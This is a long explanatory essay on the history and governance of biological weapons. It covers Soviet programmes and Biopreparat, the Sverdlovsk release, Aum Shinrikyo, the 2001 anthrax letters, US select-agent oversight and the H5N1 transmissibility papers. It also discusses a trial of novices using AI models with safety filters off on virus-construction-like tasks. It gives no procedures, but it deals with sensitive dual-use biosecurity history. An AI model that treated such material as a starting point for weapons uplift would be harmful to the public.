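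The best evidence that one country's work on biological weapons encourages another's comes from the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that an article and a book by the American scientist Theodor Rosebury, published shortly after the Second World War, helped convince Soviet leaders that germ weapons were useful. Some former Soviet weapons scientists called these publications the main reason for the programme's growth in the 1950s. In August 1967, a secret Soviet decree ordered preparations for chemical and biological warfare after a review of what looked like an extensive and successful American programme.

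There is less evidence about terrorists, but it supports the same conclusion. In a 1999 memo later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The United States had given up its own biological weapons thirty years earlier, but its officials still publicised how easy such weapons were to make.

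### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty that would ban them separately from chemical weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow at first opposed the idea but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. More than 180 countries have joined.

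Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to acquire weapons or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, or to help anyone else do any of these things. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. The convention's text does not explicitly ban use, but its members have since agreed that it covers use.

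The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may legally keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but keeping the same anthrax to develop a weapon would break the treaty. The treaty has to allow some exception because medicine and defence both need dangerous germs. But this means an honest government may look guilty if it hides its work. In *An Interview with Matthew S. Meselson* (2007), Meselson complains that secrecy in American biodefence was leading many people to believe that the country was developing new germ weapons. The later American practice of threat characterisation made this problem worse.

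No inspectors check whether members comply. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation. American officials accepted this in 1972 partly because they thought the weapons had so little military value that a country would gain almost nothing by cheating. Diplomats later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Meselson blames the American drug companies' trade association, which assumed that visits to factories would be bad for business. Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, told him that the company would have welcomed the visits, because a drug's value lies in research and trials and very little in how the factory makes it.

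Inspections might not have caught the Soviet Union either, since much of its programme looked like an ordinary drug industry. But they would have given members that complied a way to show it, which the United States lacked in its dealings with Moscow.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded

The Soviet programme began in about 1928. By the late 1960s it had weapons based on several diseases, including plague and smallpox, but it was making little progress. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant. Soviet biology had also suffered under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist. Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed his false theories on the field, and genetics was banned. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in the programme, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened the officers who wanted to close it, because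 the Americans had concluded that the weapons were not much use.

The programme survived largely because of two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist, became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers in the early 1970s. He wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind. In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly wrote to the party leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had directed the programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against sceptics in his own ministry.

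Ovchinnikov and Meselson were both scientists who had the attention of somebody close to power, and each helped to decide what a superpower did about germ weapons. But Meselson could also testify to Congress and talk to newspapers, and his opponents could reply. Few people in Moscow knew enough to argue with Ovchinnikov, because the Soviet programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one. Zilinskas thinks that only a few people on the General Staff knew about the existing programme or the plan to expand it.

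The generals also had military reasons. They believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and in 1969 they had fought China along a border of some 4,300 kilometres. Former scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that planners might have used contagious diseases against Americans who survived a nuclear war, or other diseases against China's much larger population. These are educated guesses, because the scientists lacked clearance to see war plans. If they are right, the weapons were never meant to deter anyone, since Moscow could not threaten to use weapons it denied having.

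### Did Moscow think the Americans were lying?

Every former scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing germ weapons. The KGB usually said that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings at Fort Detrick, which were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

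The United States had encouraged this suspicion. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the country had a secret biological weapons programme. The two historians call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons work. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials seem to have at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same.

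Zilinskas doubts that everyone was fooled. He thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have seen reports that the American programme had ended, but would not necessarily have passed them on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the generals get money for weapons. Smirnov had good reason to repeat the story about secret American work, and hardly anyone had the information to contradict him.

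Many of the Soviet scientists, and perhaps some of the generals, probably did believe that the United States had kept its biological weapons, but the Soviet programme did not depend on that belief. Ovchinnikov wanted funding, Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and the General Staff copied almost any new American technology. A secret weapon would also have been more valuable if the Americans really had given theirs up, because they would have been less prepared. Inspections in the United States could have removed the excuse for the programme but left these motives in place.

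### Biopreparat and the smallpox stocks

A secret 1971 decree created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but answered to the Ministry of Defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover. Some of these institutes and factories belonged to Biopreparat, and others to the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. Zilinskas lists fifteen agents that the expanded programme turned into weapons, including four that cause disease in farm animals.

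Government control does not necessarily limit dangerous knowledge to a few people. The earlier comparison with open access assumed that a government would let only 100 people hold the knowledge. If all 30,000 staff held it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year, the risk that at least one would do so is about 3 per cent a year, three times the risk from the 10,000 people in the open-access example. Most of the staff knew only part of the work, and many were technicians or guards. If one in ten could have done serious harm, the risk falls to 0.3 per cent a year, which is still thirty times the risk in the example of government control.

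The Soviet smallpox weapon is the clearest case of a trusted holder misusing its position. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories were authorised to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. In 1994 the Moscow collection moved to Vector, a Siberian institute that had been part of Biopreparat.

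The Soviet military had its own smallpox virus at an institute near Zagorsk, outside Moscow. Alibek later wrote that the military kept a stockpile of twenty tonnes. Nobody has confirmed that figure, but Zilinskas lists smallpox among the weapons of both the old programme and the expanded one. The eradication of smallpox made the weapon more dangerous because governments then stopped vaccinating against it.

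In principle, the smallpox arrangement was an excellent example of concentrated control, with two well-resourced holders approved by an international body. It seems to have kept the virus from terrorists, but it failed because one holder was also making weapons and the other could not see inside its laboratories. Supporters of keeping the two official stocks say scientists need live virus to test drugs and vaccines, and the World Health Organization's members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy the stocks.

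Smallpox also escaped from a Soviet test site on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship. Zilinskas dates the accident to 1972 and says she infected 11 others, 5 of whom died. Other accounts place it in 1971, with 10 cases and 3 deaths.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Spores had escaped from a military plant that produced anthrax for weapons, and the wind had carried them over part of the city and on to six villages. Soviet officials falsely blamed meat from infected animals.

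American intelligence agencies suspected the plant almost at once, but the official Soviet explanation of contaminated meat had some basis. Anthrax occurs in livestock in the region, and people catch it from bad meat. Meselson, whom the CIA had asked for advice, considered the explanation plausible for much of the 1980s, including after Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States in 1988. Although he opposed germ weapons, he did not recognise the denial as false while he was unable to visit the city or talk to families.

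After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led a team to Sverdlovsk. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but the team had a list of victims, the names on graves, and tissue that local pathologists had hidden from the authorities. They interviewed relatives to learn where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, a second interview with Meselson, shows him mapping the graves with Russian investigators.

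The team reported in the journal *Science* in 1994 that it had identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military plant to the edge of the city, about four kilometres away. Farther south, animals had died of anthrax in villages along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, when most of the victims had been in the strip. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever families bought and ate it, rather than mainly downwind of the plant.

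The Harvard Crimson's *Chemical Warfare Fears Misplaced, Meselson Says* gives the toll as almost 70. The hospital records were missing, so the true number may be higher. Alibek put it at over 100. The plant closed soon afterwards, but the government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

The lie lasted thirteen years, which strongly supports Tabarrok's point that secrecy stops outsiders from correcting a government's errors. The case also shows how hard it is to prove who is responsible for a release of germs. The United States had satellites, a motive to expose its rival and a suspect building, but could not prove its case until the Soviet government had fallen. If the release had been an attack, the United States would have found it hard to carry out a threat of punishment on that evidence.

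### Defectors and denials

Two senior scientists exposed more of the programme than any spy satellite did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Only insiders could reveal that the controlling state had broken the treaty, although insiders who leak are usually a danger to concentrated control.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he said that the military had caused it. He tried to close what was left of the programme, but the Ministry of Defence kept its biological institutes running and their work secret. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the sites, but according to Zilinskas it never let them into the military ones. Under Vladimir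 Putin, Russia again said that all Soviet work had been defensive.

NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says it is still unclear how much of the old capability Russia dismantled, and that analysts worry about the security of its germ collections and about other countries or groups recruiting its former scientists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because nobody outside knew what was happening in the three military institutes. The US State Department's 2021 report on treaty compliance concluded that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the convention. Its 2024 report repeated this finding, said that North Korea also has an offensive programme, and raised concerns about China and Iran.

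Russia denies the charge, and in 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The American finding deserves more weight because of the Soviet record and the closed institutes, but the State Department has published little of the evidence behind it. Without inspections, other governments have to decide whose intelligence services to believe, as they did in 1979.

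### Deaths from states and from everyone else

Japan has killed far more people with germ weapons than any other country in the last century. Unit 731, a secret army unit based at Ping Fan in occupied Manchuria, infected prisoners and cut some of them open alive. Its experiments killed at least 3,000 people, according to testimony at a Soviet trial of its staff in 1949. Japanese forces also spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns. Estimates of the deaths from these attacks range from thousands to several hundred thousand. The highest estimates are doubtful because war and hunger were already causing epidemics in China, but even the lowest exceed the toll of all known non-state attacks combined.

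The victors set a discouraging precedent for a counter-coalition of governments, because they were more interested in keeping the knowledge than in punishing those who had produced it. The United States protected the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their data. The Soviet Union tried a dozen men it had captured, but it had also learned from interrogating them, and Zilinskas thinks this helped revive its own programme.

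In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, the American defence analyst W. Seth Carus surveyed illicit uses of biological agents since 1900. He found few confirmed attacks, and most of the killers were ordinary murderers, such as a man in Calcutta who had his half-brother injected with plague in 1933. In the largest known attack by a non-state group in the United States, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The total death toll is a few dozen at most, including the five people killed by the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a government scientist.

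The record supports Tabarrok's view that governments are the main danger, but Japan caused nearly all the deaths from state programmes, in a single war. The largest confirmed toll from any other state programme is the 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, which were accidental. In Rhodesia, some investigators suspect the white government's forces of causing an anthrax epidemic that killed about 180 people during the civil war of the late 1970s, but this is disputed. Neither states nor terrorists are known to have killed many people with germs since 1945.

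The death totals also reflect who had the means to kill. Terrorists may have killed few people with germs because they weren't able to kill more, and that could change as the technology gets easier. The Soviet Union had the means to kill millions and didn't use them, so its low toll, unlike the terrorists', is evidence of restraint or of fear of nuclear retaliation. Japan used germs mainly against China, which couldn't strike back at Japanese cities with any weapon.

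## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and scientists than most terrorist groups, but it had no state programme behind it, and it failed to kill anyone with germs. In 2001, someone killed five people by posting a handful of envelopes containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The FBI concluded that the sender worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

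### A rich cult with no state behind it

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes how Asahara's prophecies changed. Asahara first said his followers would avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they were to bring it about. The last change came after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. By then its leaders had killed a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer for members' families, his wife and their baby son.

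The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports tens of thousands more in Russia and cites Japanese government estimates that Aum's assets were worth about $1 billion. Followers handed over their savings and houses, and the cult ran computer shops and noodle restaurants and sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle. It recruited physicists, chemists and doctors from leading universities, and its "ministry" of science reportedly had over 300 members. Few known groups fit Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" better, and none of those had as much money.

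In 1990 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. It sprayed the product from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody fell ill. One member fell into a vat of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult spread what it hoped was deadly anthrax in Tokyo, but the bacteria belonged to a strain used in vaccines, and as far as investigators know, nobody was harmed.

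The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill the judges in a legal dispute. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Fox News' *Study* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured, though an earlier count had just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment. In April 1995 two men with little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb they had built, far more than the two sarin attacks combined.

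Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, to find out why its biological weapons failed when its gas worked. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when he presented the findings that the main reason was that working with bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. Its leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. As a rule of thumb, the study suggests that terrorists need days to make conventional bombs, weeks for chemical weapons, months for biological weapons and years for nuclear weapons. The estimate for biological weapons assumes a more capable team than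 Aum's, which failed repeatedly between 1990 and 1993.

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either germ. If so, its first obstacle was a lack of material rather than a lack of skill, although getting the material also took skill or a willing supplier. Aum decided not to order germs from official collections, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the order. Even people who want the world to end have a reason to avoid arrest before they carry out their plans, so the risk of being traced can hinder people whom punishment would not deter.

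The police made little use of this advantage. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers took samples of the substance that had rained down on the street, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Yet when police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Senate investigators found that informants in Japan's armed forces had warned the cult of a police raid planned for March 1995, and that it attacked the subway in response.

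Japan had no nerve gas and did not need any to retaliate against the cult. Police were raiding its buildings within two days of the subway attack, and they arrested about 400 people. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, in *The Strategist*, records that Japan hanged Asahara and six other members. The executions took place in July 2018.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly a quarter of a century after Aum's attacks, those predictions had not come true. But Aum is almost the only group known to have made a large effort to use biological weapons. Even if an equally determined group had a one in five chance of succeeding, a single attempt would most likely fail.

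### Skill that instructions do not convey

The American scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have studied why biological weapons are harder to make than published descriptions suggest, and both emphasise tacit knowledge. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel argues that intelligence analysts pay too much attention to new techniques and materials and too little to the people who make them work. She found that even well-known published experiments included steps that looked routine on paper but depended on skills other scientists struggled to reproduce.

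Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares state programmes with Aum's and adds that skill belongs to teams as well as individuals. When the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, the new plant had written instructions from the old one but still needed specialists from the older laboratories and several years of work. Secrecy makes such skill harder to build, because people who are hiding cannot freely compare results, ask outsiders for help or stay in one place. On this account, policing protects the public even when it fails to find the weapon, as in Aum's panic of 1990.

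If the two scholars are right, losing an experienced scientist is worse for a government than losing a document. This supports the case for concentrated control, since a government can track a few hundred specialists more easily than it can suppress a published paper. But it also means that a large weapons programme produces dangerous people, who keep their skills when the programme closes. Most of the evidence also comes from twentieth-century programmes. Danzig, who largely agrees with the two scholars, thinks that smaller equipment and synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms) have made it easier for small groups to make weapons.

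In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information can replace practice. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each person was given tasks that together resembled constructing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them how to do the work. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

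Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to draw any conclusion from. People with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps before failing. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

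More than nine in ten participants failed although they had a laboratory, the internet and no need to hide, which suggests that a lack of information was not their main problem. But nine people with almost no training succeeded within eight weeks, which suggests that the need for tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. If each novice has an independent 6 per cent chance of success, a group of twenty has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one who succeeds. That person would still be a long way from a weapon, because the trial used harmless material at small scale and did not require anyone to release it.

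The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some of the skills, such as Aum's virologist, whom good advice might help more. It used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, so its result is better evidence of how hard laboratory work is than of what AI could contribute in late 2026.

### The anthrax letters

In the summer of 2001, Rosenau wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that only one group had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A week after the attacks of 11 September, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to NBC News and the *New York Post*. Further letters went to the offices of Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the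 FBI's Investigation* (2011). Eleven had inhaled spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had the milder skin form.

The FBI identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which American biodefence laboratories used to test vaccines. This shifted suspicion from foreign terrorists towards people with access to a laboratory. Investigators collected more than a thousand samples of the strain from laboratories and searched them for a few rare genetic variants found in the letters. They traced these to a flask at Fort Detrick, in the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, which had taken over the site's defensive work after Nixon ended the weapons programme.

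Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines, kept that flask. The Justice Department presented its case against him in the *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before each set of letters was posted, and the department said he could not give a good reason. It also accused him of giving investigators a misleading sample from his flask. It suggested that his vaccine work was in trouble and that he wanted an attack to revive interest in it. Ivins died of a drug overdose on 29 July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The department closed the case in February 2010 and declared that he had acted alone.

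If the FBI was right, one man with access did more harm with germs than a billion-dollar cult. Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps helps explain why. The amateur in the earlier example has a one in 100,000 chance of completing all five steps. An equally talented insider with only the last step left has a 10 per cent chance. A hundred such insiders are therefore as dangerous as a million outsiders who are equally determined to attack. Concentrating control reduces the number of people with access, but each of them may have already completed most of the steps.

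The army's laboratory was also part of the defence. The FBI asked it to examine the powder from the Daschle letter, and Ivins was one of the scientists who did so. When a government keeps its expertise in a few places, its investigators may have to ask suspects for help. Much of the protection came from ordinary medicine, which could be provided without an anthrax weapon. Health officials recommended long courses of antibiotics for about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores.

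### What remains disputed

No court tested the evidence against Ivins. His lawyers maintained that he was innocent, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores in the time available without anyone noticing. Investigators found no witness or physical evidence placing him at the postbox in Princeton, New Jersey, where they believed the letters were mailed. They had earlier spent years wrongly pursuing Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

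A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence alone was not enough for a definitive conclusion about the spores' origin. The genetic findings were consistent with the spores having come from the flask at Fort Detrick but did not prove it. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that science had provided leads and that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation.

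The review casts more doubt on the link to the flask than on the link to a laboratory. More than a hundred people, at Fort Detrick or elsewhere, had access to spores from that flask, and the FBI says it ruled out everyone but Ivins. If the FBI chose the wrong person from that group, the attacker was still an insider. An outsider could have stolen or inherited the Ames strain, but few outsiders would have known how to use it.

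The uncertainty is a bigger problem for deterrence by punishment. According to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), investigators spent more than 600,000 hours over seven years and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents. The attack took place on American soil, the bacteria came from a well-documented strain, and investigators had a list of laboratories to search. A foreign government responding to a similar attack would have less access to the evidence and would probably be unwilling to wait seven years.

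### More laboratories and more people with access

Congress responded to the letters by paying for much more biodefence research, and spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion a year to several billion. Universities and government agencies built high-containment laboratories, with sealed rooms, special ventilation and other protection for work with dangerous germs. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 handle germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and those at level 4 handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola.

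The number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government regulates most strictly, grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office also found that no federal agency knew the total number of high-containment laboratories. A commission created by Congress reported in 2008 that nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle select agents. Nobody has a comparable figure for 2001, because national checks on individuals began only in 2003.

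The number has since fallen. At the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people had permission and 230 institutions were registered. Of those, 181 could work at level 3 and eight at level 4. One institution may have many laboratories, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 1,362. The number of institutions has mostly declined since 2015, though it rose by four in 2024. The government decides who may hold the germs, but only 13 per cent of the registered institutions are federal, while 36 per cent are universities and colleges.

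Not everyone on the list could cause a catastrophe. Some select agents infect only plants or livestock, and about half of the institutions are registered for the germs and toxins that the government considers most open to deliberate misuse. Even so, the list has 8,902 people, close to the 10,000 in the earlier example of open access, where the risk of misuse was about 1 per cent a year.

The FBI checks applicants' records and repeats the check every three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. The check relies on records such as criminal convictions, so it cannot reveal a person's private intentions. Ivins kept his access for several years after the checks began. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who examined his records after his death concluded that his history of mental illness should have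 disqualified him from a security clearance, but nobody had put the information together.

In 2024 the programme received nine reports of losses, which it passed to the FBI, and none of theft. It knows of no deaths among laboratory workers or illness among the public caused by work in registered laboratories since 2003. This record is good evidence that the safety rules work but weak evidence about sabotage, because twenty-two years without a known attack by an insider would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance of one above about 13 per cent.

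Federal oversight also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no general federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security beyond the select agents, and that federal policy generally leaves out privately funded research. A scientist can therefore do dangerous work with a germ that is not on the select agent list.

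### Making the threat in order to study it

On 4 September 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects in threat characterisation. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb because it feared that other countries might buy real ones. A Pentagon agency had set up a small germ factory in Nevada with ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same without attracting notice. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would protect against it.

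The anthrax plan is the best argument for such work. The Russians had published their result, and the Americans had asked for a sample without getting one. If the vaccine failed, the army needed a different one, and a test could show whether it failed more reliably than reading could. This partly supports the counter-coalition argument's premise that defenders need the attacker's capability, though they needed only enough of it for a laboratory experiment, not a stockpile or a way of delivering it.

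Defensive research is harder to justify when it creates a threat that no enemy is known to have. The list of imaginable germs has no natural end, and a defence against one may be useless against the next. Researchers who invent a new weapon to study it may also be the first to make it, which creates something new for a thief or a disloyal colleague to take. The 2001 letters suggest that this danger is real, because if the FBI is right, the anthrax in the only fatal germ attack on the United States in modern times came from a biodefence laboratory.

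The projects also gave other governments reason to suspect the United States. The biological weapons treaty permits protective work with germs, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such explicit exception. Officials in Washington had disagreed about whether the CIA's model bomb was legal. The United States had not mentioned the projects in the declarations that treaty members exchange each year, and it had rejected the draft inspection system weeks before the *Times* story. An official in Moscow who read about a model bomb and a factory in the desert could easily have concluded that the KGB had been right about secret American work.

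After the letters, the government made threat characterisation permanent by building a new laboratory for the Department of Homeland Security at Fort Detrick. A government can avoid some of the alarm this work causes by announcing that it is testing a vaccine against a particular strain, inviting foreign scientists to visit, and letting outside experts decide whether each experiment is necessary. It has better reason to keep the results secret, because an attacker who learned that the vaccine fails against a strain would know which germ to use. But secrecy also prevents most of the world's vaccine researchers from working on the problem.

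## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 the American government had to decide what to do about dangerous research that had never been secret. It had funded two teams that made H5N1, a bird flu virus, able to spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The experiments suggested that it could gain that ability.

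Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. He called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

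### Two votes by the advisory board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on legitimate research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers but had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. It worried less about accidents in laboratories trying to copy the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board asking whether "malevolent individuals, organizations, or governments" could use the knowledge to start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918.

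The board was willing to let authorised researchers see the details, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan that would have given them the full papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments worked out what to do, but the pause lasted a year.

After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* in June.

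Members gave two reasons for changing their minds. The first was that they had come to think the viruses less dangerous than they first seemed, partly because Fouchier explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The second was that there was no good international way to send the details only to the people who needed them. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on." This second reason matters only if the viruses were dangerous, because the journals should have published the details of fairly safe viruses anyway. In that case, the board approved the publication of dangerous information because no system existed for sharing it selectively.

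### Who needed the details

The case for withholding the papers was that a skilled virologist who could not have devised the experiments might still have been able to copy them. Fouchier had already told other scientists in a talk in Malta that the experiment could work, but withholding the papers might have kept the method from some of them for a few years.

Withholding the results would also have made it harder to watch for the next pandemic. H5N1 was circulating among poultry in Asia and Egypt, and the laboratories there that examined samples needed to know which genetic changes were dangerous. An attacker could use the same list of changes as a guide, so it is hard to publish the warning without revealing the method. Sharing the list only with vetted laboratories would have meant choosing them in dozens of countries and trusting all their staff. A group large enough to monitor the virus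 might have been too large to keep the list secret. Poorer countries also had reason to resent a plan that let rich ones decide who could read the results. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending flu samples abroad because it feared it could not afford the vaccines made from them.

Laboratories have since used the results, but it is hard to show that this prevented any harm. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew on both papers to compile a list of important H5N1 mutations for laboratories that monitor the virus. Defenders of the experiments also cite Cambodia, where in 2013 scientists found changes in virus from patients that resembled some of those in the ferret studies. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, the CDC checked samples from patients for known mutations, though earlier and safer research had identified many of them.

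Critics reply that laboratories examine most circulating viruses too late or not at all, and that a mutation can have different effects in different strains. They think other methods would do more for surveillance and vaccine design at less risk. There is no known outbreak in which the two papers helped officials recognize a danger they would otherwise have missed. No known attack has used the papers either, but biological attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that publication was safe.

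### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export. European rules require a licence to send some technical knowledge abroad if it could help someone make weapons, and the government decided that these rules covered a manuscript going to an American journal. Fouchier disagreed but applied for a licence anyway. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted it in April 2012, about a month after the American board's second vote.

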